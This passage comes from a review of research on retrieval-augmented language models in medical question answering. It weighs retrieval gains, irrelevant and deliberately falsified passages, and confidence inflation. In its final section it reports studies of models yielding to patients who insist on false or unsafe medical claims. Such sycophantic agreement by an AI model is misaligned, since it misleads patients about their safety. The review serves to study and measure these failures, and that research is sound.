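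Accuracy without retrieval also varied by subject. It was 95% for statements about proteins, 55% for hormones and 41% for signs and symptoms. The hardest signs and symptoms included swallow syncope (fainting brought on by swallowing). Terms in the weak categories tended to appear less often in PubMed. This suggests that retrieval should help most with rare facts, but the published results don't test this directly because they report gains by model, not by type of fact.

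### Med-RISE and its filters

Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety*, distinguished several kinds of error, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues measured only one. They tested a system called Med-RISE with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGLM-6B. The 800 questions came in equal parts from MedQA, the Indian entrance exams in MedMCQA, a corrected version of PubMedQA and a set of eye-medicine questions that Zheng's team wrote.

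Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 80.8% for GPT-4 and from 47.6% to 63.9% for GPT-3.5. Vicuna gained 13 percentage points and ChatGLM 9.8. Two physicians checked the models' step-by-step reasoning for hallucinations, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The share of GPT-4's responses with any hallucination fell from 35.3% to 22.5%. The paper labels all these changes as per cent, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by about 36%.

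For the breakdown by type, the physicians used 50 questions, which gave 200 answers from the four models with Med-RISE and 200 without.

| Type of hallucination | Without Med-RISE | With Med-RISE | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 42.5% | 21.5% | 21.0 | 49% |
| Cannot be verified (fabrication) | 19.0% | 13.0% | 6.0 | 32% |
| Departs from the instructions | 11.5% | 7.5% | 4.0 | 35% |
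| Contradicts the supplied context | 14.5% | 7.0% | 7.5 | 52% |
| Reasoning and answer do not match | 23.5% | 17.5% | 6.0 | 26% |

The abstract summarizes this as a fall of 13.5% in factuality hallucinations and 5.8% in faithfulness hallucinations. These figures are averages of the percentage-point falls in the first two rows and the last three, respectively. They don't measure the change in the share of answers with at least one error of either kind, and they make the two kinds look more different than they were. Factuality labels fell from 123 to 69, or 44%, and faithfulness labels from 99 to 64, or 35%. The largest relative fall was in contradictions of the context, which is a faithfulness error. The smallest was in mismatches between reasoning and answer, the category closest to reasoning errors, which fits the expectation that documents supply facts more readily than logic. However,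 50 questions are a weak basis for ranking five categories.

It is unclear how much of this came from retrieval, because Med-RISE does much more than retrieve. A model first rewrites the question. The system then fetches five passages from a local database and searches 200 trusted sites through Google. A model summarises the results and writes an answer. Finally, a model splits the answer into claims, compares them with outside sources, keeps the ones it labels true and applies 24 safety rules. Zheng and colleagues compared the whole system with the bare model but did not test a version with retrieval alone. The last stage could lower the hallucination count by deleting sentences, even if the retrieved passages had not improved the first draft.

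Some of the improvement may also come from overlap between the test questions and the sources Med-RISE searches. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, and Med-RISE searches PubMed, so it could sometimes have found the very abstract behind a question. GPT-3.5 gained 27.5 points on PubMedQA but only 5.5 on MedMCQA, a difference too large to be due to chance. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 also gained 23 points on MedQA, whose questions do not come from PubMed abstracts.

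### Plain retrieval under expert review

Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested retrieval without the extra stages. They put 100 real patient questions and 100 exam-style cases to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved passages. MedCPT, a search model trained on PubMed queries, picked the 16 best matches for each one from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

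The first problem was that the search returned mostly irrelevant passages. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages were. Together, the passages covered a third of the necessary statements. Coverage was better for patient questions (40%) than for exam cases (26%), whose long histories add details that can lead the search to irrelevant passages.

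The models then used the retrieved passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant ones and Llama-3.1 only 28%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant.

Answers got slightly worse with retrieval. The share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o, a net loss of 12 answers in 200, and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama-3.1. The accuracy of individual statements dropped by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama-3.1. The share of necessary statements that Llama-3.1 included also fell by 5.4 points, while GPT-4o's share barely changed.

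The experts agreed only moderately on factuality (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a net loss of 12 answers is small. On the full exam set that the researchers drew their cases from, accuracy with retrieval fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama-3.1. These results are good evidence that this standard design did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm, at least for GPT-4o.

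Retrieval also produced gains that the average doesn't show. When the search found support for a necessary statement and the model cited it, GPT-4o included the statement 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% without retrieval, and Llama-3.1 included it 56.9% of the time, compared with 50.5%. When the search found no support, Llama-3.1's rate fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, so the irrelevant passages seem to have displaced statements it would otherwise have included. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retrieval because it groups statements partly by whether the model used the passage well.

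In one of the errors, GPT-4o with retrieval was asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time and called 400 mg the safest dose. The retrieved passages were accurate and on topic. Several of the studies had used 400 mg as a standard single dose, but they were not designed to find the safest one.

### What rewriting, filtering and checking add

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then added two stages. In query rewriting, which resembles Med-RISE's first step, the model drafts an answer and the system uses that draft as the search query. In filtering, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on the experts' relevance labels discards passages before the model sees them. The team then measured accuracy on five sets of exam questions. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results with 16 passages.

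| Question set | No retrieval | Retrieval alone | With filter | With rewriting | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.6% |

Averaged over the five sets, retrieval alone added about 1 point, and retrieval with both extra stages added about 6. If Med-RISE worked similarly, most of its 13-point average gain in accuracy would have come from stages other than the search. The comparison is loose, because Med-RISE used different models and sources and filtered the answer rather than the passages, but it suggests that retrieval alone did not produce the whole gain.

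Kim, Sohn and colleagues report larger gains in their abstract, of up to 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of six settings for the number of passages. On MedMCQA, the best setting was 32 passages, and retrieval alone accounted for 9.2 of the 12 points.

Rewriting probably helps because a draft answer uses the vocabulary of the documents that would support it. Rewriting raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant to MedQA questions from 13% to 32%. But a wrong draft could steer the search towards the wrong documents.

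*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tests a check of finished answers similar to the last stage of Med-RISE. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against five retrieved guideline passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claims that the checker had refuted. The study therefore measures how well retrieval corrects a draft, and has no arm in which the model reads the guideline before answering. Four search configurations, each run three times, produced 1,920 final answers.

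An internist confirmed 59 distinct errors in the first drafts, in 39 of the 160 questions. About 42% gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and another 24% misstated the strength or direction of a recommendation. Outright inventions were rare. Retrieval ought to fix such errors of detail, because the drafts roughly matched the guideline's recommendations and one row of a table would give the correct detail.

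In the study by Masimov and colleagues, wrong claims fell from 284 before correction to 49 after it, a reduction of about sixfold. A genuine error remained in 32 final answers, or 1.7%. The researchers describe the improvement as roughly an order of magnitude, but they are comparing the 284 wrong claims with the 32 answers.

Both counts also leave out errors that the checker missed. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting, that implies an error rate of 3.2%, or about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the checker accepted, roughly one for every four answers. The estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (95 to 963) is above 49. The 1.7% therefore covers only detected errors that the process failed to remove, and the true share of answers with an error is probably several times higher.

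Only about 47% of the claims that the checker refuted on the first pass were real errors, and the rewriting itself introduced 17 of the 49 errors that remained. A filter like the one in Med-RISE may have deleted many true statements, and a hallucination rate would not measure that loss.

### Better sources and better readers

Restricting the search to good sources can make a large difference. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck and colleagues (2025) asked three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, 130 questions based on the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines. They asked each question four times, first with the open web and then with the search limited to the academy's website and journals. Two neurologists scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed closely (kappa = 0.86).

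Sonar, the weakest model, rose from 60.4% correct to 78.1%, a gain of about 18 points. Sonar-Pro rose from 79.8% to 87.7% and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro from 81.2% to 89.0%, gains of about 8 points each. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site.

OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that searches only biomedical literature, got 82.5% right. It returned the same text on every repeat, so its score is based on 130 distinct answers and has a margin of error of six or seven points either way, which makes it hard to rank against the restricted Perplexity models. It also had a harder search, because the question writers worked from the academy's guidelines and the restricted models looked only where those guidelines are published. A doctor who doesn't know in advance which society issued the relevant rule would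 gain less from restricting the search this way. Every system in the study used retrieval, so the results show how much better sources help but not how the models would have done without retrieval.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten question sets, with retrieval from four collections ranging from PubMed abstracts and textbooks to Yahoo Answers. In most settings, expert and lay collections produced scores within two points of each other. On open-ended questions, the best collection raised a model's average score by at most 1.18 points. The one large gain was on BioASQ, a set of expert questions grounded in PubMed papers, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21.65 to 27.43 when it could search PubMed. On exams, retrieval often lowered accuracy. The same model averaged 82.8% without documents and between 77.3% and 80.9% with them, depending on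 the collection.

The open-ended answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which is a poor guide to medical accuracy because it measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference text. If the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen after 28 weeks of pregnancy", an answer that drops the word "not" would score about 0.94 out of 1. A system could also correct many lookup errors without changing its score much.

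Some of the exam figures are also odd. Llama-3.1-8B scores 80.8% on MedMCQA without retrieval here but 52.8% in Kim, Sohn and colleagues' tests, a gap too wide to be explained by differences in sampling. A starting score that high leaves less room for retrieved documents to improve it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 91.7% on MedQA when retrieving from Yahoo Answers and 81.1% when retrieving from textbooks. Anonymous web answers are unlikely to help that much more than textbooks on a medical licensing exam, so something other than the quality of the sources probably contributed to the gap.

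Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence. Another possible explanation, based on Kim, Sohn and colleagues' relevance counts, is that the search returns too few relevant passages. Both studies used MedCPT as one of their search methods. If four in five retrieved passages don't bear on the answer, switching collections may change little, however well the model uses evidence.

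*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It describes an assistant for midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android phone and searches 87 guideline documents on maternal and newborn care. Ren tested the search separately and found it only a few points behind the best of seven methods. Yet when the phone's small model, Gemma 4 E4B, was given the top three passages, the average quality of its answers was unchanged or slightly lower, and larger models did worse with the passages than without them. A language model scored the answers, after Ren had compared its ratings with physicians'. The average again combines two groups of questions. Answers were specific and usable where the collection held the right passage, and vague where it did not.

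The neurology result fits this pattern because the restricted search covered a collection that included the right document for every question. A respected collection helps when it contains the answer, and textbooks or PubMed abstracts often do not.

### When the model already knows

Retrieval can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the balance depends on how many of each there are. Let $c$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without documents, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that retrieval repairs, and $h$ the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The change in accuracy is

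$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = (1-c)\,r - c\,h,$$

which is positive only if $r/h$ is greater than $c/(1-c)$.

GPT-4o answers 92.2% of Kim, Sohn and colleagues' MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval would have to correct its wrong answers at about 12 times the rate at which it turns right ones wrong to break even. Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA at every number of passages tested, and did the same on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where the model also started high. Llama-3.1-8B starts at only 13.6% on the much harder MedXpertQA, so retrieval would raise its accuracy there even if it turned right answers wrong at six times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. With rewriting and filtering added, GPT-4o also gained 6.6 points on MedXpertQA and 3.4 on MedMCQA, but nothing on the three sets where it started high.

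Training a model on medicine removes some of the errors that retrieval would otherwise correct. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compares the two methods in models with 4 billion parameters, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Replacing the general model Gemma 3 with MedGemma, its medically trained relative, raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Adding retrieved passages gave neither model a significant gain. The paper suggests several reasons, including that the collection was broad but not authoritative, that a small model has trouble reading three passages while solving the question, and that MedGemma had probably already learned much of the material. In Li, Wang and colleagues' test, where the search was nearly ideal, two medically trained models still gained 9 or 10 points from retrieval, compared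 with nearly 17 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Retrieval helps only when a model lacks a fact but can recognise it in the retrieved text, so weaker models do not necessarily gain more. In Li, Wang and colleagues' test, models of moderate ability gained most, while GPT-4o needed the documents less and the smallest model could not handle them. Med-RISE shows a similar pattern, with the largest gain for GPT-3.5 and the smallest for ChatGLM-6B, the smallest model in the study.

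The case for retrieval is strong in principle for recent facts, because a model cannot have learned a rule that appeared after its training, so $c$ should be low. In the cardiology study, 37 of the 606 refuted claims followed a different edition of the guideline from the one in the collection. Kim, Sohn and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. Neither result shows how many such errors retrieval would have prevented.

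Most of these comparisons do not include the frontier models of 2026. GPT-5.4 is the most recent large model among them, and it wrote its first drafts without seeing any guideline text. It made errors on about a quarter of the cardiology questions, which shows that stronger models still need to look up thresholds and grades of recommendation, even if they have little room to improve on MedQA. Giving GPT-5.4 the relevant guideline passages before it answered the same 160 questions would show how many of those 59 errors retrieval can prevent.

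## Which errors remain, or appear, once sources are retrieved?

Some errors remain after retrieval, and others come from the retrieved passages, even when the user's question contains no error, as in "Can I take ibuprofen for back pain at 32 weeks?"

### Working links, unsupported statements

Retrieval reduces invented references the most. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether a model's sources support its medical answers. The system generates questions from Mayo Clinic patient pages, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. A model answers each question and lists its sources. The system then splits the answer into statements, and GPT-4 checks each one against those sources. The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 statement-source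 pairs.

Four of the five models often gave web addresses that did not lead to a valid page. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searches the web before answering, did not, presumably because it took its addresses from the search results. Yet about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The models without search did worse, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers had support for every statement.

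An unsupported statement may still be true, as two of the published examples show. In one, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic machines. American resuscitation guidelines did recommend 360 joules for monophasic machines, so the advice was probably right and only the citation was wrong. In the other, the model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups. Stanford HAI reports that the source concluded the opposite, but the sentence quoted in its report seems to be about whether each criterion has an equal impact, rather than whether the criteria apply equally to everyone. The 30% is therefore a rate of faithfulness errors, and the rate of factual errors was probably lower.

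The figure may also understate bad citations, because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited a different one for it. A patient who clicks the link beside such a statement could find nothing relevant there.

Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only about a quarter of four-statement answers would be fully supported ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$), but more than half of GPT-4's answers were. The type of question is part of the reason. GPT-4 did better on questions based on the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate than on those based on Reddit posts, which often have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine. Only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions were fully supported, so laypeople, who are least able to check a source, get the worst sourcing.

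GPT-4 judged these answers, including its own, but its verdicts matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians matched each other. The greater weakness is that all five models date from early 2024 or before. In a later review, Kim, Sohn and colleagues found that more than half of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were irrelevant, and the same was true of Llama-3.1-8B. Their review counted citations while SourceCheckup counted statements, so the two results don't show a trend. Neither study tested the frontier models of 2026.

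### Errors of timing and cause

Reasoning errors are harder to define than wrong citations, and the most quoted figure on them comes from a paper with two quite different versions.

In the first version of their paper, Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared five ways of asking a model Med-HALT's questions: the bare question, a system prompt that discouraged invention, an instruction to think step by step, retrieval through MedRAG, and a Google search. Step-by-step prompting helped most models. Search had a more uneven effect, giving Gemini 2.0 Thinking its best score but helping DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less.

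The paper reports these results by model and method but not by test, so it cannot show whether retrieval helped on the False Confidence Test, in which the model has to judge a wrong answer that the prompt presents as correct. In four of Med-HALT's seven tests, the model has to give the titles or links of PubMed papers, which a search engine can look up, so a pooled gain from search could come entirely from those four.

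Two further details make the comparison hard to interpret. Kim, Jeong and colleagues describe MedRAG as drawing on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, but the toolkit they cite searches collections of text, so it is unclear what the models received. Besides accuracy, they report a similarity score that averages how close the output is to the right answer and how close it is to the question. A wrong reply that ibuprofen is safe at 32 weeks of pregnancy would probably score well, because it shares nearly all its words with both.

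A second experiment in the same version is more informative about reasoning, though it had no search step. Five models put the events of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in order, interpreted the laboratory results and proposed diagnoses. Each prompt supplied parts of a case report, such as the case presentation and, for the diagnosis task, the laboratory data and images. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the errors. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6% for ordering events, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22.0% for diagnosis, while OpenAI's o1 had rates of 0.25%, 0.25% and zero. The unit behind these percentages is unclear, since 0.25% cannot be a share of 20 cases, so the ranking is more informative than the values.

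The annotators' examples include errors that another search would not have fixed, because the facts were already in the prompt. A timeline for a patient with opioid use disorder left out the history of oxycodone and cocaine use. In a cancer case, a model left out a very high lactate level, which can mean that the tissues are short of oxygen. It also listed simultaneous events as if one had followed the other.

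The revised version's abstract, which covers 11 models and seven tasks, attributes 64 to 72% of residual hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning. This often-quoted figure appears only in that version. The abstract gives no result for retrieval, so we can't assume that "residual" means "left over after retrieval". If the figure also held for models that answer without documents, a perfect source could directly remove at most 28 to 36% of their hallucinations.

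That ceiling would not apply to every kind of question. When GPT-5.4 answered questions on cardiology guidelines from memory, about two-thirds of its errors were wrong numbers or misstated recommendations, which a source can correct. The answer to a guideline question is usually in one sentence or table row. A case history requires the model to work out the order and causes of events, so reasoning errors should make up a much larger share of its errors. Med-RISE's results are consistent with this, since mismatches between reasoning and answer fell less than any other type of hallucination.

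A small test from March 2026 shows that newer models can make such errors too. HLTH (2026) describes a patient whose cough started before the first dose of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes a dry cough. Because the cough came first, the drug cannot have caused it. Of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro got this right consistently, Grok 4.20 did so only when it spent long enough on the problem, and the other 11 failed every time. One case written as a trap cannot give an error rate, but it suggests how retrieval could make a reasoning error worse. A search for "enalapril" and "cough" would return accurate, relevant passages saying that enalapril causes cough, which would all support the wrong conclusion.

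One explanation, from Wang and Khatibi (2025), is that doctors reason along causal chains, linking symptoms to the disease process and weighing competing diagnoses, but medical retrieval systems fetch passages without representing such chains. This is plausible for questions where the literature contains the missing causal link. It explains the enalapril case less well, because the answer there depends on a date in the patient's own history, which no document collection contains.

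Some evidence also suggests that models can read each passage correctly and still fail to combine them. *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called MedRGB. In one test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B answered a short side question about each relevant passage before answering the main exam question. A model-based grader, which gave half marks for partly correct replies, scored the side answers above 80% throughout. But when all the passages were relevant, answers to the main question were slightly less accurate than with ordinary retrieval. The side questions helped mainly when most passages were irrelevant, probably by steering the model towards the useful ones.

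### Irrelevant passages

MedRGB's other tests vary the passages. The models it tested are now obsolete, so the benchmark is mainly of historical interest, but few medical studies have controlled passage quality so closely.

In the test for irrelevant passages, Ngo and colleagues mixed relevant passages with ones retrieved for other questions. They added "insufficient information" to the answer options and told the models to fall back on their own knowledge if they were certain. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with five passages, except in the first column, which comes from a separate run without documents.

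| Question set | No passages | Five irrelevant | One relevant, four irrelevant | Five relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 82.9% | 9.4% | 60.8% | 81.6% |
| PubMedQA | 47.0% | 0.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| MedQA | 79.2% | 54.6% | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| MMLU | 88.3% | 43.5% | 66.5% | 80.0% |

When given five irrelevant passages, the model usually chose "insufficient information", even on many questions it could answer correctly without any documents. The result is more often a missing answer than a false one, and in medicine a missing answer is often safer. But it doesn't help the woman with back pain if a chatbot that could have given her the rule about week 28 declines to answer because the search returned five passages about arthritis.

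In Kim, Sohn and colleagues' review, the search found nothing relevant for 31% of the questions. In MedRGB, a single relevant passage among five recovered much of the loss seen when none was relevant. This suggests that a retrieval system should be judged by how often it finds nothing useful, as well as by the average relevance of what it finds.

Even with five relevant passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.3% on MedQA when it could decline to answer, compared with 77 to 79% under ordinary retrieval with the same number of passages and no option to decline. Ngo and colleagues take this to mean that models answer some questions under ordinary retrieval without enough confidence or context. If so, some of the extra correct answers would be lucky guesses. The models also had trouble recognising relevant passages when there were no irrelevant ones for comparison. In that condition, GPT-3.5 classified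 only 58.3% of the BioASQ passages correctly.

### False passages

A model may decline to answer if a retrieved passage is irrelevant, but it can repeat the errors in a false one. For MedRGB's misinformation test, GPT-4o made small, persuasive edits to relevant passages so that each supported a wrong answer to a side question. In the running example, such an edit might change "avoid after 28 weeks" to "avoid after 36 weeks". Despite a warning in the prompt that some documents could contain factual errors, the models accepted most of the planted errors as true, and their accuracy on the main question fell as the share of altered passages rose.

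Accuracy on the main question was still higher with false passages than with irrelevant ones. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the models took useful information from the altered documents, which is likely because each edit changed only one detail of a relevant passage. The prompt for this test also seems not to have offered "insufficient information" as an answer, so the models could not lose marks by declining. The comparison does not show that false passages are less harmful than irrelevant ones, because a passage that is wrong only about the week of pregnancy may help a model answer an exam question and still endanger the woman who asked about week 32.

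Unlike MedRGB, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) separates the questions a model could already answer from those it could not, though it tests general knowledge. Its 100 questions come from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions that includes some health topics. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, which were all correct, all false or mixed. The correct passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones in an encyclopedic tone.

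If $W$ is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without documents, and $E_c$ is the subset that it gets wrong with passages of type $c$, the override rate is

$$\text{POR}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{|W|}.$$

| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two correct, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One correct, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

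False passages did harm. One model correctly said that the human brain contains 86 billion neurons, then changed its answer to 97 billion, the number in the false passages. But misinformation doesn't explain most of the overturned answers. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers with supposedly correct passages and 42 with false ones, so the false information added 14 losses. For Llama, it added 7. Most neighbouring rows differ by only a few questions, and Llama did better with three false passages than with two by a single question.

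The surprising figure of 28 probably overstates how often retrieved text overrides good knowledge even when the text is right. Yigit-Sert chose the passages by keyword match with the question and its answer, cut them to three or four sentences and did not check each one by hand, so many may have been on topic without containing the answer. She told the models to use the passages and counted any reply that did not express the correct fact as wrong. A model that knew the answer but replied that the passages did not settle the question would therefore have been counted as losing it. Her confidence ratings support this explanation.

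### Wrong answers that sound sure

Yigit-Sert also rated how assertively each answer was worded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. She then compared the average rating of the wrong answers in each condition with that of the wrong answers given with correct passages:

$$\text{CI}_c = \overline{\text{conf}}(E_c) - \overline{\text{conf}}(E_{\text{clean}}).$$

This "confidence inflation" was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama with three false passages. With one false passage among three, it was still 1.165 for GPT-4o and 0.873 for Llama.

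Since no rating can exceed 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers with correct passages must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 had the lowest rating. These look more like hedged replies that never reached an answer than false claims picked up from Wikipedia.

The two averages cover different answers to partly different questions. One group is mostly hedged replies, and the other is mostly definite claims copied from false passages. The experiment therefore shows that when the sources are wrong, the resulting errors tend to come without any hedging that might warn a reader. This finding is the more important one for a patient, although it rests on one person's ratings of two older models. Whether false text also makes a model surer of an error it would have made anyway remains unshown.

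Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured confidence from the model's own probabilities. They used 1,000 questions from PubMedQA and 2,206 from MedMCQA, all with a written explanation of the right answer. If $v_i$ is the log-probability that a model assigns to option $i$ of $J$, its normalised probability is

$$P(x_i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{v_j}},$$

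and the highest of these counts as the model's confidence. They added the explanation alone, the explanation with two irrelevant passages, or three irrelevant passages.

The effect depended heavily on the model. On MedMCQA, the confidence of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model averaged 0.62 when it was right and 0.51 when it was wrong. Adding three irrelevant passages before the question raised these averages to 0.90 and 0.80, leaving the gap at about 0.1. A confidence threshold that once separated doubtful answers from firm ones would then accept nearly all answers.

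Llama-2-70B's results were more sensible. Its confidence in right answers rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with the explanation and stayed at about 0.41 with irrelevant passages. PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, became much less confident when given any passages, whether its answer was right or wrong. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, which is fair for most of the nine models but not for Phi-3.5.

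Some of the probabilities are implausible as measures of confidence. With documents, Llama-3.1-70B averaged a probability of only about 0.33 on four-option questions, barely above the 0.25 of an even spread, and the choice of documents made almost no difference. A model of that ability should distinguish more sharply between the options, so the prompt or the scoring method probably failed to measure its confidence accurately. The study is good evidence that retrieval can inflate some models' confidence, but it does not show how large the effect typically is. Developers who want a system to decline when unsure would need to set its confidence threshold again after adding retrieval, using the same model and the same kind of passages.

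### Accurate statements that mislead

Every error discussed so far has involved a mismatch with the source or the facts, but Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an answer can mislead patients without either. From a large-scale analysis of queries on topics including disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures, they report that retrieval-based systems tend to take facts out of context, leave out important sources and reinforce patients' misconceptions. The first two problems can occur even when the question is neutral.

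An answer can be true and supported by its source but still mislead a patient. Suppose a patient asks how safe an operation is, and the search returns a study in which 1% of patients had a serious complication. The model reports that figure with a working link but leaves out that the study covered only specialist centres and relatively young patients. A national registry with a higher rate is missing from the prompt because the search ranked it too low. An older patient at a small hospital would get the wrong idea of the risk from this answer.

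In answering the ibuprofen question, a chatbot could accurately repeat the NHS page's line that a short course may be acceptable, depending on the week of pregnancy, without telling a woman at 32 weeks that it is too late for her. SourceCheckup would count the statement as supported, but she could still conclude that a few days of ibuprofen is fine.

Examples like these establish the central claim of Wong and colleagues, that accurate sentences with valid sources do not guarantee a safe answer, but not how often such answers are unsafe. Every summary leaves something out, so a measure of misleading answers needs a rule for which omissions count as errors. A workable rule would be to count an omission if the missing information would change what a careful patient does. That rule would count leaving out the week of pregnancy, but not the name of the enzyme that ibuprofen blocks.

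It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from retrieval. Wong and colleagues argue that patients may interpret an AI-generated answer very differently from the original source. An analysis of queries can show that answers are poor, but showing what patients conclude from them would take an experiment in which some people read the answer and others read the source. A third group would need to read an answer written without retrieval, since models also drop qualifications when they have no sources. Retrieval adds to the problem when it splits a document and passes on only a paragraph that lacks the warning. Systems can reduce this by supplying the surrounding text, but they would still have to recognise which part of it matters to a woman in week 32.

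## How often do models accept a wrong medical suggestion, and why?

When a user insists on a false medical claim, such as that ibuprofen is safe right up to birth, models accept it in anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases, depending on the study. Much of that variation comes from how the simulated user behaves and what the researchers count as acceptance.

### How hard the user pushes

The mildest form of pressure on a model is a single false claim, as in the experiments by Christophe and colleagues and Ping and colleagues. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (Hazare, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 200 synthetic cases. Each case started from a unanimously correct treatment recommendation, which nine personas then challenged.

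Other studies apply pressure over several turns. Manoranjan and colleagues' simulated patient insists for three turns. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues use four pushbacks that grow from mild confusion to open scepticism. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient first asks about an unsafe belief, then cites personal experience, friends and outside material, and finally demands agreement. They ran these on 20 model configurations with four prompts each, for a total of 48,000 conversations. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, simulated an emergency department where a patient spends ten exchanges demanding a scan, an antibiotic or an opioid that guidelines advise against.

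| Study | Pressure | What counts as giving in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christophe and colleagues | One plain suggestion | Switching from the right option to the suggested one | Adjusted score of 0.00 to 0.10 for six leading models |
| Ping and colleagues | One false claim, no verified answer in the prompt | Endorsing the claim | 3.7% with the question, 7.8% after the answer |
| Hazare and colleagues | A challenge from a persona | A sycophantic response | 2.4% to 15.3%, depending on the model |
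| Manoranjan and colleagues | Three turns | The patient's belief becomes the leading diagnosis | 23.2% on average |
| Joy and Farhan | Four turns after the question | Any support for the unsafe belief | 21.9% to 67.9% of answers, depending on the model |
| Kim, Luo and colleagues | Four turns | Any reversal of the first diagnosis | 5.8% to 95.3%, depending on the model |
| Peng and colleagues | Ten turns | Agreeing to the unneeded treatment or scan | 0% to 100%, depending on the model |

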